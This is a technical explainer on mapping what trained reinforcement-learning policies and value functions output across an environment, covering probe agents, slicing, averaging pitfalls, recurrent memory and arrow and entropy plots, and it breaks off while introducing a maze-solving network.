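# Mapping what trained reinforcement-learning policies and value functions do at every position

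## Policies, value functions and the reason to map them

Behavioural mapping is a method for studying agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by rewards. An investigator computes what the trained agent would do at each of many positions in its environment and draws the results on a plan of that environment. Arrows can show the actions the agent would take, and colours can show the reward it expects from each position onward. Researchers have drawn such maps since at least 1990, at first for small simulated mazes and later for deep neural networks, whose behaviour nobody can simply read from their weights.

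A small example helps define the terms. One prey and two predators move in a walled square arena. This is a simplified version of a pursuit task on which Mi, Li and colleagues trained simulated swarms in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026). The prey is the agent. The *state* is the full condition of the world at one moment: where all three animals are, which way they face and how fast they move. The prey's network receives only an *observation*, the part of the state that the designers chose to encode, such as each predator's position relative to the prey. If two states produce the same observation, a network without memory responds to both in the same way.

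At every time step the agent takes an *action*, for instance a turn or a burst of speed. The world moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. In the example the prey receives −1 when a predator touches it, which ends the episode, and 0 at all other times. (The full task also charges the prey for the energy it spends.)

The *policy*, or actor, is the function that turns an observation into an action or into a probability for each action. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2024) describes agents trained to find their way through a simple maze. Their policy was a neural network that took in 36 numbers, which described the distance and colour of the walls along 12 lines of sight, and put out four probabilities, one each for turning left, turning right, moving forward and staying put.

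### Return and value

An agent that cared only about its next reward would walk into traps, so training aims at the *discounted return*, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the current action, and the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that comes 20 steps later (k = 20) is worth 0.99 to the power 20, or about 0.82. With γ = 0.9, the same reward is worth about 0.12. The discount factor therefore sets how far from a reward its influence is visible on a map of values. The influence halves about every 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and in fewer than 7 steps at γ = 0.9.

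The *value function* gives the average return from a state onward:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, G_t \mid s_t = s \,\right]$$

The formula includes the policy, π, because a position's value depends on the policy that will act from it. The same corner of the arena may be safe for a prey that dodges well and fatal for a clumsy one. Some agents instead learn an *action value* Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that.

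In the arena, the value of a position combines how likely capture is with how soon it would come. The same value of −0.82 may mean either certain capture 20 steps from now or an 82 per cent chance of capture on this step and safety otherwise.

### How an actor and a critic train together

In *actor-critic* training, the agent learns an estimate of its value function, the *critic*, alongside the policy. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* set out the loop in 1990. After each action, the program compares the critic's prediction before the step with the reward received plus the discounted prediction after it. The difference is the *temporal-difference error*, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s and s′ are the states before and after the step. Suppose the prey turns away from a predator, moves from a position the critic values at −0.30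 to one it values at −0.10, and receives no reward. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.99 × (−0.10) + 0.30, or about +0.20, so the step went better than predicted. The update raises the critic's estimate for the old position and makes that turn more probable there. A negative error lowers the estimate and makes the action less probable. Dayan's *Navigating through Temporal Difference*, from the same year, explained the idea without the algebra, saying that an agent can tell whether a move helped if it can predict its distance from the goal before and after the move.

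As Sutton pointed out, the critic's values describe the agent's current behaviour, and they approach the values of the best possible behaviour only as the policy approaches that behaviour. A low value on a map can therefore mark a position that the agent handles badly, even if a better agent would handle it well. Training also corrects the policy and the value function only from the experience it supplies, so their outputs for situations unlike any in that experience are extrapolations. On a map, these look the same as other outputs.

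### What an average score hides

Researchers usually grade a trained agent by an average, such as its success rate or its mean time to the goal. Two prey that each escape from 90 out of 100 starting positions get the same score, even if one fails at ten positions scattered around the arena and the other fails at all ten positions in one corner. The second prey has a specific fault that someone could find and perhaps repair.

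In *A nonlinear hidden layer enables actor-critic agents to learn multiple paired association*, Kumar, Tan and colleagues (2021) simulated rat-like agents in a square arena with six hidden reward sites, where a cue on each trial indicated which site held the reward. The simpler agents' mean time to the reward fell below that of a control agent that could not learn, and levelled off at 110 seconds, but they chose among the six sites no better than chance. Their paths and maps suggested that they had learned to stay away from the edges, where there was no reward, which is enough to shorten the search. An example agent's map showed high values in one broad hump near the middle of the arena, with arrows pointing away from the walls, and looked much the same for every cue. An agent with an additional nonlinear layer cut the time to 13 seconds, and its maps differed from cue to cue, with the arrows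 leading to the correct site.

A better-chosen summary statistic had already revealed the failure here. Kumar and colleagues also measured the share of time the agents spent near the correct site, which was at the chance level of one in six. The maps showed what the agents were doing instead.

A difference between agents can also stay hidden because it depends on the state of the environment rather than the agent's position. In Liu and Borisyuk's maze, a wall was sometimes open, creating a shortcut, and how often it was open during training varied between agents. By the end of training, all the agents did equally well when the wall was closed. When it was open, agents that had seen it open in 10 per cent of training episodes took the shortcut only about half the time, while those that had seen it open in 30 per cent or more took it nearly always. Tests with the wall closed would have missed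 this difference, and a map drawn only for that condition might have missed it too.

Averaging results can discard a map of an agent's performance. To plot his learning curves, Dayan paused the learning at intervals, started the agent from every square of a grid, counted the steps it took beyond the minimum, and averaged the counts. Before he averaged them, the counts showed where on the grid the agent did badly.

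### Three questions about a trained agent

Suppose the prey in the arena turns sharply left. *Attribution* methods score how much each input feature in its observation contributed to that one decision. A common method, SHAP, applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the members of a coalition, and divides the network's output among the inputs in the same way. It might show that the bearing of the nearer predator accounted for most of the turn.

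*Internal analysis* examines what the network's hidden units encode. Liu and Borisyuk recorded the units of their agents' memory layer during 100 test episodes, laid a 30 by 30 grid over the maze, and coloured each grid point by a unit's average activity when the agent was nearby. By comparing patterns across the whole layer, they also found that it carried information about the agent's route as well as its current location. Their heatmaps show activity inside the network, though they are easy to mistake for behavioural maps. A unit can be active somewhere without affecting what the agent does there.

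*Behavioural mapping* shows what the agent would do elsewhere, such as whether it would still have turned left if the prey had stood a little further to the right. Attribution can't show this, because the nearer predator's bearing may dominate the decision at both positions even though the agent turns in opposite directions. But a map doesn't show which input caused the difference, so the methods work better together. Mi and colleagues combined them by running SHAP to find the influential features and then introducing the Agent Response Map, which plots an actor's or critic's output across positions.

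*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) has no separate category for mapping. It reviews more than 250 papers, with 2024 as the cutoff year, and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. The nearest category to mapping is "visual analysis", which is the least studied of the four ways of explaining a policy, with 10 works. In contrast, 88 works make the policy itself readable, for example as a decision tree, or imitate it with something readable, and 54 score the features behind single actions. Most of the 10 visual analysis works are about something other than mapping. Three examine the internal representations of networks that play Atari games, two plot quantities such as reward or confidence, and five are interactive tools. At least one of these tools, PolicyExplainer, displays the policy and the value function.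 Only two works in the survey compare one policy with another, and without such a comparison no one can say what is special about a map.

These counts probably understate how common the practice is. Saulières searched for papers that propose or use explanation methods, and all 10 date from 2016 or later. By 2016, researchers had been drawing policies and values over space for a quarter of a century, usually to illustrate papers about something else.

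### From gridworlds to deep networks

Sutton's 1990 paper contains an early map of this kind. His agent had to cross a 6-by-9 grid maze. One version learned only from real steps, while another also rehearsed 100 imagined steps for each real one, using a model of the maze that it learned as it went. The learning curves showed that rehearsal helped a great deal. To show why, Sutton drew each version's policy halfway through its second trip, using arrows in the squares to show the action probabilities. The version without rehearsal had learned only the last step before the goal, while the other had arrows across a large part of the maze.

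Researchers began plotting value surfaces to find faults. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Boyan and Moore, 1994) tested what happens when a smooth fitted function replaces the table that stores one value per state. In its simplest test, the goal is in one corner of a square, and the true cost of reaching it forms a tilted plane. A quadratic function can represent a plane exactly, but the method still failed with one. Plots of the surface at successive iterations show how. At intermediate stages the fitted function had to be level in the middle and bend down at the goal, so it set the costs too low in the opposite corner. Each round of updates then enlarged the error, until the resulting policy led away from the goal. A neural network also failed, on a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. A sharp edge in a value map can be correct, however. The true value function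 for the car task has a cliff, because below a certain speed the car has to back up and take a run at the hill.

The next year, Sutton reported good results on the same tasks in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (the two papers share a main title). He used overlapping grids of tiles in place of Boyan and Moore's mostly global functions, and he let the agent learn along the paths it actually travelled. One of his plots shows the learned values for the car after 428 steps, before it had ever reached the goal, and the surface already has a definite shape. Every step cost 1 and all estimates had started at zero, so that shape can only reflect where the car had been and how the tiles spread each update to nearby states, not where the goal was.

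Neuroscience is another source of these maps. Rats have *place cells*, neurons that fire when the animal is at a particular location. In 1997 Foster, Morris and Dayan, in *Hippocampal Model of Rat Spatial Abilities Using Temporal Difference Learning*, built an actor-critic agent that used simulated place cells. Like a rat in the equivalent experiment, the agent had to find a hidden platform in a pool of cloudy water. The critic was a weighted sum of place-cell activities, the actor consisted of eight "action cells", and the discount factor was 0.99. Foster and colleagues drew the value surface at several stages of learning, with the policy and the swimming path beside it. The drawings show value spreading outward from the platform across the pool. Kumar and colleagues followed the same plan 24 years later in their coloured maps with white arrows.

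By the 2020s researchers were drawing such maps for deep networks too, including a convolutional agent that solves mazes and the swarms of Mi and colleagues. The maps look alike but differ in how much of a policy or value function they show. Sutton's maze had at most 54 squares, so his arrows showed the entire policy. In the pool with a fixed platform, position was the only input to the actor and critic, so a surface over the pool also showed everything. Kumar and colleagues had to add the cue as an input, so they needed a separate map for each cue.

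The arena with two predators is well past that point. Its state takes twelve numbers: two position coordinates, a heading and a speed for each of three animals. A flat map can vary only two of them, so it is a *slice*, with the other ten fixed at values that somebody has to choose.

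## How a probe agent is placed and queried

To draw a slice, an investigator uses a *probe agent*, a hypothetical agent set down at a chosen position only to compute what the network would output there. The procedure is short enough to write as a recipe:

1. Freeze the scene at one moment, with every other agent's position, heading and speed, and switch learning off.
2. Choose a grid of positions.
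3. Put the probe on the first grid point and choose its heading and speed.
4. Build the observation that an agent in that state would receive.
5. Run the network once on that observation.
6. Record the output.
7. Take the probe away and repeat from step 3 at the next point.

Most of the programming goes into step 4, because a network's inputs usually include more than the agent's position. Groß, Klauck and colleagues mapped agents that play Racetrack, a game in which a car must cross a gridded track without hitting the walls, in *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*. Their networks also take in the distance to the track's edge in eight directions and three measures of distance to the goal, so the mapping tool needed its own copy of the game to compute those eleven numbers for every state. The agent in *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control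 Policies* (2011) chooses its moves from images, without access to its coordinates, so a map of its policy needs the corresponding image for every grid point.

If the policy outputs probabilities, it is better in step 6 to record the probabilities themselves, or the mean action, than one random draw per point. Random draws would add noise to the map that looks like spatial detail.

Running the network takes very little time. Groß and colleagues ran about 733,000 evaluations in 3.2 seconds on a desktop computer, covering ten networks at 606 positions with 121 velocities per position.

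### The arena in numbers

In this example, the two predators are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), with x pointing east and y pointing north, and the walls are at ±2 in both directions. A grid point every 0.1 units gives 41 × 41 = 1,681 positions, and the probe faces north at each one. The mapped output is the actor's turn rate, where a positive number means a left turn.

At the grid point (0.5, 0), the observation contains each predator's position minus the probe's:

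$$(1, 0) - (0.5, 0) = (0.5, 0)$$

$$(-1, 0) - (0.5, 0) = (-1.5, 0)$$

One predator is half a unit to the probe's right, and the other is one and a half units to its left. Suppose the network returns a turn rate of +0.8 radians per second. Mi and colleagues' simulation adds the turn rate times the time step to the old heading. With a step of 0.1 seconds, the probe would turn 0.08 radians, or about 4.6 degrees, to the left, away from the nearer predator. The investigator colours the point to represent +0.8 and moves on to (0.6, 0), where the predators' relative positions are (0.4, 0) and (−1.6, 0).

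The observation in the full pursuit task is longer. It holds the prey's own position, velocity and orientation, then the relative position and orientation of up to six predators and six other prey, nearest first, with zeros in unused places. Every entry that depends on the probe's position has to change when the probe moves. If the relative positions are those for (0.5, 0) but the own-position entry is still (0, 0), the network will return a number for a state that can't exist.

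Some designers encode relative positions in the agent's own axes, as distances to its right and straight ahead. For a north-facing probe, these axes match the compass, so the numbers above are the same in both encodings. If the probe faced east at the same point, the nearer predator would be 0.5 ahead and the other 1.5 behind.

### Why the real agents must not react

Mi and colleagues call their probe a virtual agent. It is a prey that receives observations of the predators and prey around it but does not appear in any other agent's observations.

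If the predators could observe the probe, they would turn towards it and move while the investigator worked through a few hundred grid points, so neighbouring pixels would come from different scenes. The real prey would react too, because each observes only the six prey nearest to it, and a visible probe could take the place of one of them.

An action map made this way describes one instant. The colour at (0.5, 0) shows the turn a prey would make there with the predators in their current positions. If both predators closed in on that point a moment later, a new map could look quite different. To follow such changes, Mi and colleagues drew maps at three times in one run, t = 0, 80 and 146. They held the predators still until t = 100, let them hunt, and stopped them again at t = 150. The predators are therefore in the same places in the first two maps. If the virtual prey also had the same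 heading and speed in both, any difference between those maps must come from the real prey, which had gathered in the meantime.

Value maps are a partial exception. Freezing the scene fixes the critic's input, but the critic learned from episodes in which the predators gave chase, so its value estimates already include their usual reactions.

An added probe also observes one more prey than a real prey would, because all the real prey are still in the scene. In a swarm of 50 prey, one more makes little difference. In the arena with a single prey, the probe would observe a second prey, which never happens when a network is trained with only one. In that case, the investigator should replace the real prey with the probe.

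In *Long Short-Term Memory for Spatial Encoding in Multi-Agent Path Planning*, Schlichting, Notter and Fichter (2022) mapped a policy for simulated aircraft. They fixed the position and bearing of every vehicle but one, moved the remaining one to each position in the plane, always pointing in the positive x direction, and coloured each position by the change of bearing that the policy commanded. In their simplest scene, the single fixed vehicle sits at the origin and points in the negative x direction.

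The 2022 study makes the Agent Response Map's claim to novelty look too broad. Mi and colleagues, who do not cite that study, present the map as a new tool and, to their knowledge, the first to reveal how agents coordinate their actions to produce collective behaviour. They may be right about coordination, since Schlichting and colleagues used their map to check how one vehicle avoids collisions. Mi and colleagues also added an extra, invisible agent that leaves a running swarm undisturbed, and they mapped the critic as well as the actor. But the core method of moving one agent over all positions and plotting its commanded turn was at least four years old. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* had already shown a learned policy sampled at regularly spaced points of a maze in 2011, and Sutton had used arrows to show one at every square of a gridworld in 1990.

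### Queried positions and visited positions

Many published maps are built from recordings of agents moving freely, not from queries at chosen positions. Kumar and colleagues let their simulated rats run with learning switched off and divided the arena, 1.6 metres on a side, into a 15-by-15 grid of bins. For each bin, they took the mean of the critic's output and the vector sum of the actions over all the moments an agent spent there. The resulting map shows only what happened at places the agents visited, although it looks just like a queried map.

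Such a map has gaps because the agents started only from the midpoints of the four walls and a well-trained one goes fairly directly to the reward, so bins away from those routes are visited rarely or never. Kumar and colleagues pooled 200 simulations of each type of agent for some of their maps, which fills gaps but blends agents that learned separately. An arrow drawn from a sum, unlike one drawn from a mean, grows with the number of visits, so unless the plotting software rescales the arrows, a long one may mark either a strong preference or just a frequently visited bin.

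A map binned from an agent's visits also depends on the agent's habits. Suppose the prey in the arena always turns away from the eastern predator well before it gets close, so that it is already heading west whenever it passes through (0.5, 0). The binned map would show "straight on" there, while a map queried with a north-facing probe would show a left turn. Both maps are correct, but someone who compared them without knowing how each was made might conclude that one of the networks was faulty.

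Two measures in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) make the difference precise. They compare a pair of policies, π and π̂, on a 5-by-5 grid:

$$d_{\text{action}} = \sum_{i,j,k} \left|\pi_{ijk} - \hat{\pi}_{ijk}\right| \qquad d_{\text{state}} = \sum_{i,j} \left|p_{\pi}(i,j) - p_{\hat{\pi}}(i,j)\right|$$

Here π with subscripts i, j and k is the probability of moving in direction k from cell (i, j), and p is the share of all time steps that the agent spends in a cell, estimated from 10,000 episodes. The first distance can be computed from queries alone, while the second requires running the agents. If two deterministic policies differ in a single cell, the first distance is 2 wherever the cell lies, because one direction loses a probability of 1 and another gains it. The second distance is zero, apart from sampling error, if neither agent ever enters that cell,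 but it can be large if every episode starts there, because the agents may diverge immediately. A queried map shows the disagreement equally clearly in both cases, so readers can't tell from it whether the disagreement matters in practice.

One advantage of visited maps is that the agent reaches each bin with a heading, speed and memory produced by its own behaviour. For a queried map, the researcher has to choose these, and some combinations may be ones the agent could never reach.

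### What a flat map leaves out

For a map of turn rates, heading is the most awkward of the missing variables. At (0.5, 0) the nearer predator is to the east, so a prey facing north escapes by turning left and one facing south escapes by turning right. Both turn towards the west, but the slices for the two headings show opposite colours. A reader therefore needs to know the probe's heading to convert a colour into a direction over the ground. Schlichting and colleagues give the heading of their probe, but Mi and colleagues do not state what heading or speed they gave the virtual prey.

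The simplest treatment is to *fix* each missing variable at one value and report that value. The map is then easy to read, but what it shows may not hold at other values. Groß and colleagues compared a Racetrack network at the end of training with a copy saved after 70 per cent of the training episodes. At zero velocity, the final network left the car standing at several positions from which the earlier copy set off towards the goal. They concluded that the earlier copy was the better policy, but zero velocity is one slice out of 121, so this comparison can't show whether the final network also drives a moving car worse.

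A second option is to *average* over the missing variable. It gives one map for all headings, which is tempting, and for turn rates it can go badly wrong. Imagine a hand-written prey that always turns at full rate away from its nearest predator, +1 when the predator is on its right and −1 when it is on its left. Now put a probe at any position and average its output over N evenly spaced headings:

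$$\bar{a}(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a(x, y, \theta_i)$$

The predator is on the right for half of the headings and on the left for the other half, so the prey's average turn is 0 at every position in the arena. The map would be blank, as if the prey swam straight ahead, even though it always turns as hard as it can.

Converting each turn into a direction over the ground before averaging avoids some of the cancellation. With a turn of 30 degrees, the north-facing probe at (0.5, 0) ends up facing along (−0.5, 0.87) and the south-facing one along (−0.5, −0.87). Their mean is (−0.5, 0), which points due west, away from the predator. Directions can still cancel, however. If a prey flees west when slow and east when fast, the average would still be zero. A second map of the spread, or of the mean size of the turn regardless of its sign, would reveal the cancellation. In the hand-written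 example, the mean size is 1 everywhere. Averaging also needs weights. Equal weights for all headings are the usual default, though a real prey near a wall is unlikely to face it as often as it faces away.

The remaining option is to *sweep* the variable, drawing one map for each of several values. Eight headings give eight small maps, which fit on a page, and eight headings at five speeds give forty. Sweeping the whole state is impractical. A slice of the arena holds ten numbers fixed, so trying ten values for each would produce ten billion maps. Computing them at the speed of Groß and colleagues' tool would take more than two years, and nobody could look at them all.

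Attribution can help the investigator decide which variables to sweep. In Mi and colleagues' SHAP analysis, the nearest predator's relative position had the strongest influence on the turn rate. The swarm still formed and aligned when they retrained the prey without their neighbours' orientations, but the coordination disappeared when they removed relative positions instead. For this policy, it makes sense to vary the predators' positions before their orientations, although the retraining tests concern the whole swarm and do not rule out an effect of orientation on a single prey's turn.

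The effects of other agents add up only sometimes, so sweeping over many agents can't always be simplified by combining maps for two. In Schlichting and colleagues' scene with three fixed vehicles, the pattern around the vehicle far from the others looked much like the two-vehicle map, shifted to the new position. The other two vehicles stood about 14 metres apart, and the zone of large commanded turns around them grew beyond what their separate patterns would give, which kept other vehicles away from the pair.

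### Several velocities in one cell

Groß and colleagues show part of a sweep in a single picture. A Racetrack state consists of a cell and a velocity, which is given by two whole numbers. The driver either accelerates by one unit in one of eight directions or keeps the same velocity. The tool draws a small symbol, or *glyph*, for each state. When the user selects several velocities, it shrinks the glyphs and arranges them within the cell by velocity. A glyph at the centre of the cell stands for a car at rest, one to the right of centre stands for a car moving right, and glyphs farther from the centre stand for faster cars. With velocities from −5 to 5 along both axes, each cell holds 121 glyphs.

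The simplest glyph is a coloured raindrop whose tip points in the direction of the chosen acceleration. For "leave the velocity alone" the tip points straight up out of the track, so that from above the drop looks like a black disc. A second glyph combines all nine actions. It weights each acceleration by its action value, or Q-value, and averages:

$$\vec{d} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \omega_i \, \vec{a}_i$$

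The vectors a are the nine accelerations, and ω is the Q-value cut off at ±100 and scaled to between −1 and 1. The aim was to show at a glance how firmly the network prefers one direction, but opposite accelerations cancel, just as opposite turns do. The sum is zero whether all nine actions are excellent or all nine lead to a crash. Leaving the velocity alone has an acceleration of (0, 0), so the Q-value of that action does not affect the sum. In each of these cases the tool draws the same upright black drop that the first glyph uses for "leave the velocity alone".

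The third design, the Q-glyph, avoids this by showing every value separately, with eight spikes around a central ring, but it takes more effort to read. Of the 20 testers, all of whom knew the field, 55 per cent preferred the plain raindrop and 30 per cent the Q-glyph, and those who chose the Q-glyph were mostly the more experienced. Glyphs also depend on Racetrack being small, because two extra variables with whole-number values fit into a cell, but the ten that remain in the arena would not fit.

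### A probe has no past

So far the network's output has depended only on its current observation. A *recurrent* network also carries a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that it updates at every time step and uses as memory:

$$h_t = f(o_t, h_{t-1})$$

The new hidden state h depends on the current observation o and the previous hidden state, and the action depends on h. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) summarises the standard view that the hidden state compresses all past observations and actions into an estimate of the current state of the world. A prey with such a memory could keep track of a predator that had gone out of range. A newly placed probe has no past observations, so the investigator has to supply the hidden state too.

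Published maps have mostly avoided this problem. Mi and colleagues' networks have no memory. Schlichting and colleagues used a recurrent network, but it processes the list of other vehicles one at a time and resets at every time step. Kumar and colleagues mapped an agent with working memory. The agent received the cue only during the first five seconds of a trial, and a ring of units then maintained the corresponding activity. Because they binned positions that the agents had visited, each agent still had its own memory in every bin. If they had instead queried the same agent at each position with no activity in the ring, the map would have contained no information about which of the six sites held the reward.

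One option is to leave the memory *blank*, usually by setting it to zeros. For a network that starts each episode this way, the map shows what the agent would do if an episode began at each position. The agent may act differently at the same position in mid-episode. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) measured this difference in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. Their agents crossed unfamiliar simulated houses, sensing only their own movement, and reached the goal in 95 per cent of episodes. The researchers then limited the memory by rebuilding it at every step from zeros and only the last k observations. With k = 1, success fell to nearly zero. Every output on a blank-memory map is a k = 1 output, so an agent that followed such a map of this policy would almost never reach the goal.

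Memory matters less in some tasks than in others. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) describes a test that used a simple decoder to estimate an agent's position in a maze from its hidden state. The decoded position was uncertain at the start of an episode and became nearly exact as the agent made observations. In a second, symmetrical maze, the decoder was right only 68.5 per cent of the time for one of the agents. The researchers suspected that this agent did not need to know which half of the maze it was in. For such an agent, a blank memory might distort the map much less.

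A second option is to *copy* the hidden state of a real agent at the frozen moment and give it to the probe at every grid point. The network really produced this memory, but for a different place. If the real prey has just had a predator on its left, and the probe stands on the other side of that predator, the memory and the observation together imply a sudden jump. Networks can be sensitive to such jumps. Wijmans and colleagues could tell from their agents' hidden states, with 98 per cent accuracy, whether the last action had ended in a collision, although the agents had no collision sensor. The hidden states presumably reflected movements that did not go as expected, and a jump of several metres between two steps is also highly unexpected.

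Copied memory can still be useful in a new place. Wijmans and colleagues took the memory an agent had built up on its way to a goal and transplanted it into a second agent. The second agent did far better on the same route than it would have without that memory, and it took shortcuts. (They also call this second agent a "probe", but it walks through the house.) However, the second agent has its own recurrent network and starts at one end of the route. The experiment shows that the memory contains information about the house, but it does not show that the first agent would act normally if placed at an arbitrary position with its memory intact.

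The third option is a short *run-up*, in which the probe runs for some steps before the recorded one so that the network builds its own hidden state. The investigator must then choose how the probe arrives. If the policy steers, the probe may never reach the intended grid point. If the investigator moves it along a fixed path, the network receives a history of moves it would not have made. Holding the probe still for a while is easier, and the hidden state then reflects an agent that has been standing still.

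Using a run-up also assumes that the memory's starting value fades before the recording. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) gives some support for this. It reports that, across a range of tasks and network types, the hidden states of trained recurrent policies settle into stable cycles that attract nearby trajectories, so small differences at the start should die out. But the shape of the cycle depends on the task, and the policy settles into it only after it has identified the task, so different histories could lead to different cycles. In Wijmans and colleagues' test, performance also kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, during which the agent travels 89 metres on average. A run-up of ten or twenty steps would leave out most of the history that agent uses.

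The closest comparison of these options comes from training, where the same difficulty arises. In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent agents on stored fragments of earlier play. A fragment begins in the middle of an episode, so the network needs a hidden state to start from. This can be all zeros, the state saved when the fragment was recorded, or a state built up by a "burn-in", in which the network processes the first part of the fragment. The research group vitalab (2020) reports in its notes on the paper that zeros distorted the Q-values considerably more than a saved state did, and that the distortion was smaller by the end of the fragment, when the network had had time to recover. The burn-in did not seem to reduce the distortion, but it did improve the agent's final reward.

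These results don't carry over directly to maps. Lecture slides from UT Austin list "representational drift" as the drawback of saved states, because the network has changed since it produced them. A map uses one finished network, so its copied memories are never out of date, though they may not fit the position being probed. The method of checking does carry over. An investigator can draw the map twice, starting the run-up once from zeros and once from a copied memory. If the two maps differ, either the run-up was too short or the network responds to its distant past, and the hidden state should be swept along with heading and speed.

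## Maps of what the policy would do

Once the probe has returned an output at every grid point, the investigator has to decide how to draw it. A policy that chooses among five moves returns five probabilities per position, and no reader can take in five numbers at each of several hundred squares. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, reduced them to one arrow by subtracting the probability of each move from that of its opposite:

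$$x = \pi(\text{right}\mid s) - \pi(\text{left}\mid s) \qquad y = \pi(\text{up}\mid s) - \pi(\text{down}\mid s)$$

This is the probability-weighted sum of the move directions, where right counts as (1, 0), left as (−1, 0), up as (0, 1), down as (0, −1) and staying put as (0, 0). Suppose that at one square the policy gives right 0.6, left 0.1, up 0.2, down 0.05 and staying put 0.05. Then

$$x = 0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5 \qquad y = 0.2 - 0.05 = 0.15$$

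The arrow (0.5, 0.15) is about half a square long and points right and slightly up. It shows the agent's average movement in one step when no wall is in the way. The agent never moves in that direction, because it can only move along the grid.

The arrow's length is a poor measure of how settled the policy is. A policy that always goes right has an arrow of length 1. The length drops to 0.71 if the policy goes right half the time and up half the time, and to 0 if it goes right half the time and left half the time.

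### What a missing arrow can mean

Suppose the prey in the arena has these five moves and stands at the origin, midway between the predators to its east and west. A sensible policy might move it up half the time and down the other half. On the map, this prey would look the same as one that stays still.

| Right | Left | Up | Down | Stay | Arrow | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
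| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | (0, 0) | 2.32 |

Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023) pointed out this ambiguity in a blog post about the same network, published some months before the paper and also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. Five probabilities that sum to 1 leave four numbers free to vary, and an arrow has only two, so two degrees of freedom are missing. For the arrow (0.5, 0.15), they are the a and b in

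$$\text{right} = 0.5 + a, \quad \text{left} = a, \quad \text{up} = 0.15 + b, \quad \text{down} = b, \quad \text{stay} = 0.35 - 2a - 2b$$

The arrow is the same for any a and b that keep every probability at or above zero. The example above has a = 0.1 and b = 0.05. If both are zero, the agent never goes left or down but stays put 35 per cent of the time. If a = 0.175 and b = 0, the agent steps left, against the arrow, 17.5 per cent of the time and never stays put.

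Turner and colleagues found the arrows good enough in practice for judging the mouse's behaviour by eye. A cheap improvement is to colour each square by the policy's *entropy*, which measures how widely it spreads its probability:

$$H(s) = -\sum_{a} \pi(a\mid s)\,\log_2 \pi(a\mid s)$$

Entropy is 0 when one action is certain and 2.32 bits when all five are equally likely, so it distinguishes staying put, an even split between two actions and indifference in the table. But it adds only one number where two are missing, so it can't distinguish every policy. The table's left–right and up–down splits, for example, both have an entropy of 1 bit. At the few squares where the difference matters, it is simplest to print all five probabilities.

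The maze network has 15 outputs for five actions because Langosco and colleagues, who trained it, used one architecture for several games. Seven of the outputs do nothing in the maze. Turner and colleagues added up the outputs for each action before drawing their arrows, and entropy should be calculated from the same sums. Otherwise a mouse that is certain to stay put could appear to have an entropy of up to 2.81 bits, because its probability could be spread over seven outputs with the same effect.

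### Turns and compass directions

The prey in the full pursuit task outputs a turn rate, which is in the *body frame* because left and right depend on which way the prey is facing. A *world-frame* output, such as "move east", is the same direction for every heading.

This is why north-facing and south-facing prey get opposite colours on a turn-rate map even when they flee the same way. Multiplying the turn rate ω by the direction to the prey's left converts it to the world frame and removes the difference:

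$$\vec{u} = \omega\,(-\sin\theta,\ \cos\theta)$$

Here θ is the heading, measured anticlockwise from east. At (−0.5, 0), half a unit east of the nearer predator, a north-facing prey might flee by turning right at −0.8 radians per second. Its θ is 90 degrees, the unit vector to its left is (−1, 0), and the arrow is −0.8 × (−1, 0) = (0.8, 0). A south-facing prey would turn left at +0.8 radians per second, and because the unit vector to its left is (1, 0), the arrow is again (0.8, 0). Drawing the prey's new heading after one time step would be less useful, because a turn of 4.6 degrees is barely visible.

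A zero in the converted arrow is also ambiguous. An east-facing prey at (−0.5, 0) is already fleeing and does not need to turn. A west-facing prey at the same position is heading straight for the predator, but its average turn is also zero if its policy treats left and right alike. The map should therefore show the probe's heading beside the arrows.

World-frame arrows are useful for showing where an agent goes, and body-frame colours for showing what its network outputs, such as whether it favours turning one way.

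In *Learning Pregrasp Manipulation of Objects from Ungraspable Poses* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), the policy's outputs were already in world coordinates, so the researchers didn't need to convert them. A robot arm pushes a flat box that is too wide for a gripper against a wall and tips up one side, so that a second arm can grasp it. At each step the policy shifts the first arm's tip by up to 2.5 centimetres horizontally and vertically, and changes its pitch slightly. The researchers drew the shifts as arrows over a vertical plane with the pitch fixed, so the picture shows only a slice of what the policy does.

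They interpreted the arrows as a field of attraction that guides the tip back to its path after a disturbance. The picture alone is weak evidence for this, because the arm's pushes move the box, which changes the arrows. Their physical tests are more convincing. The arm kept the box up when they dropped two cups of modelling clay on it at once from half a metre.

### A mouse, a maze and a piece of cheese

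Langosco and colleagues trained the maze network to study *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process images patch by patch. It takes in a 64-by-64-pixel image of the whole maze and has no memory. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Training lasted 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes.

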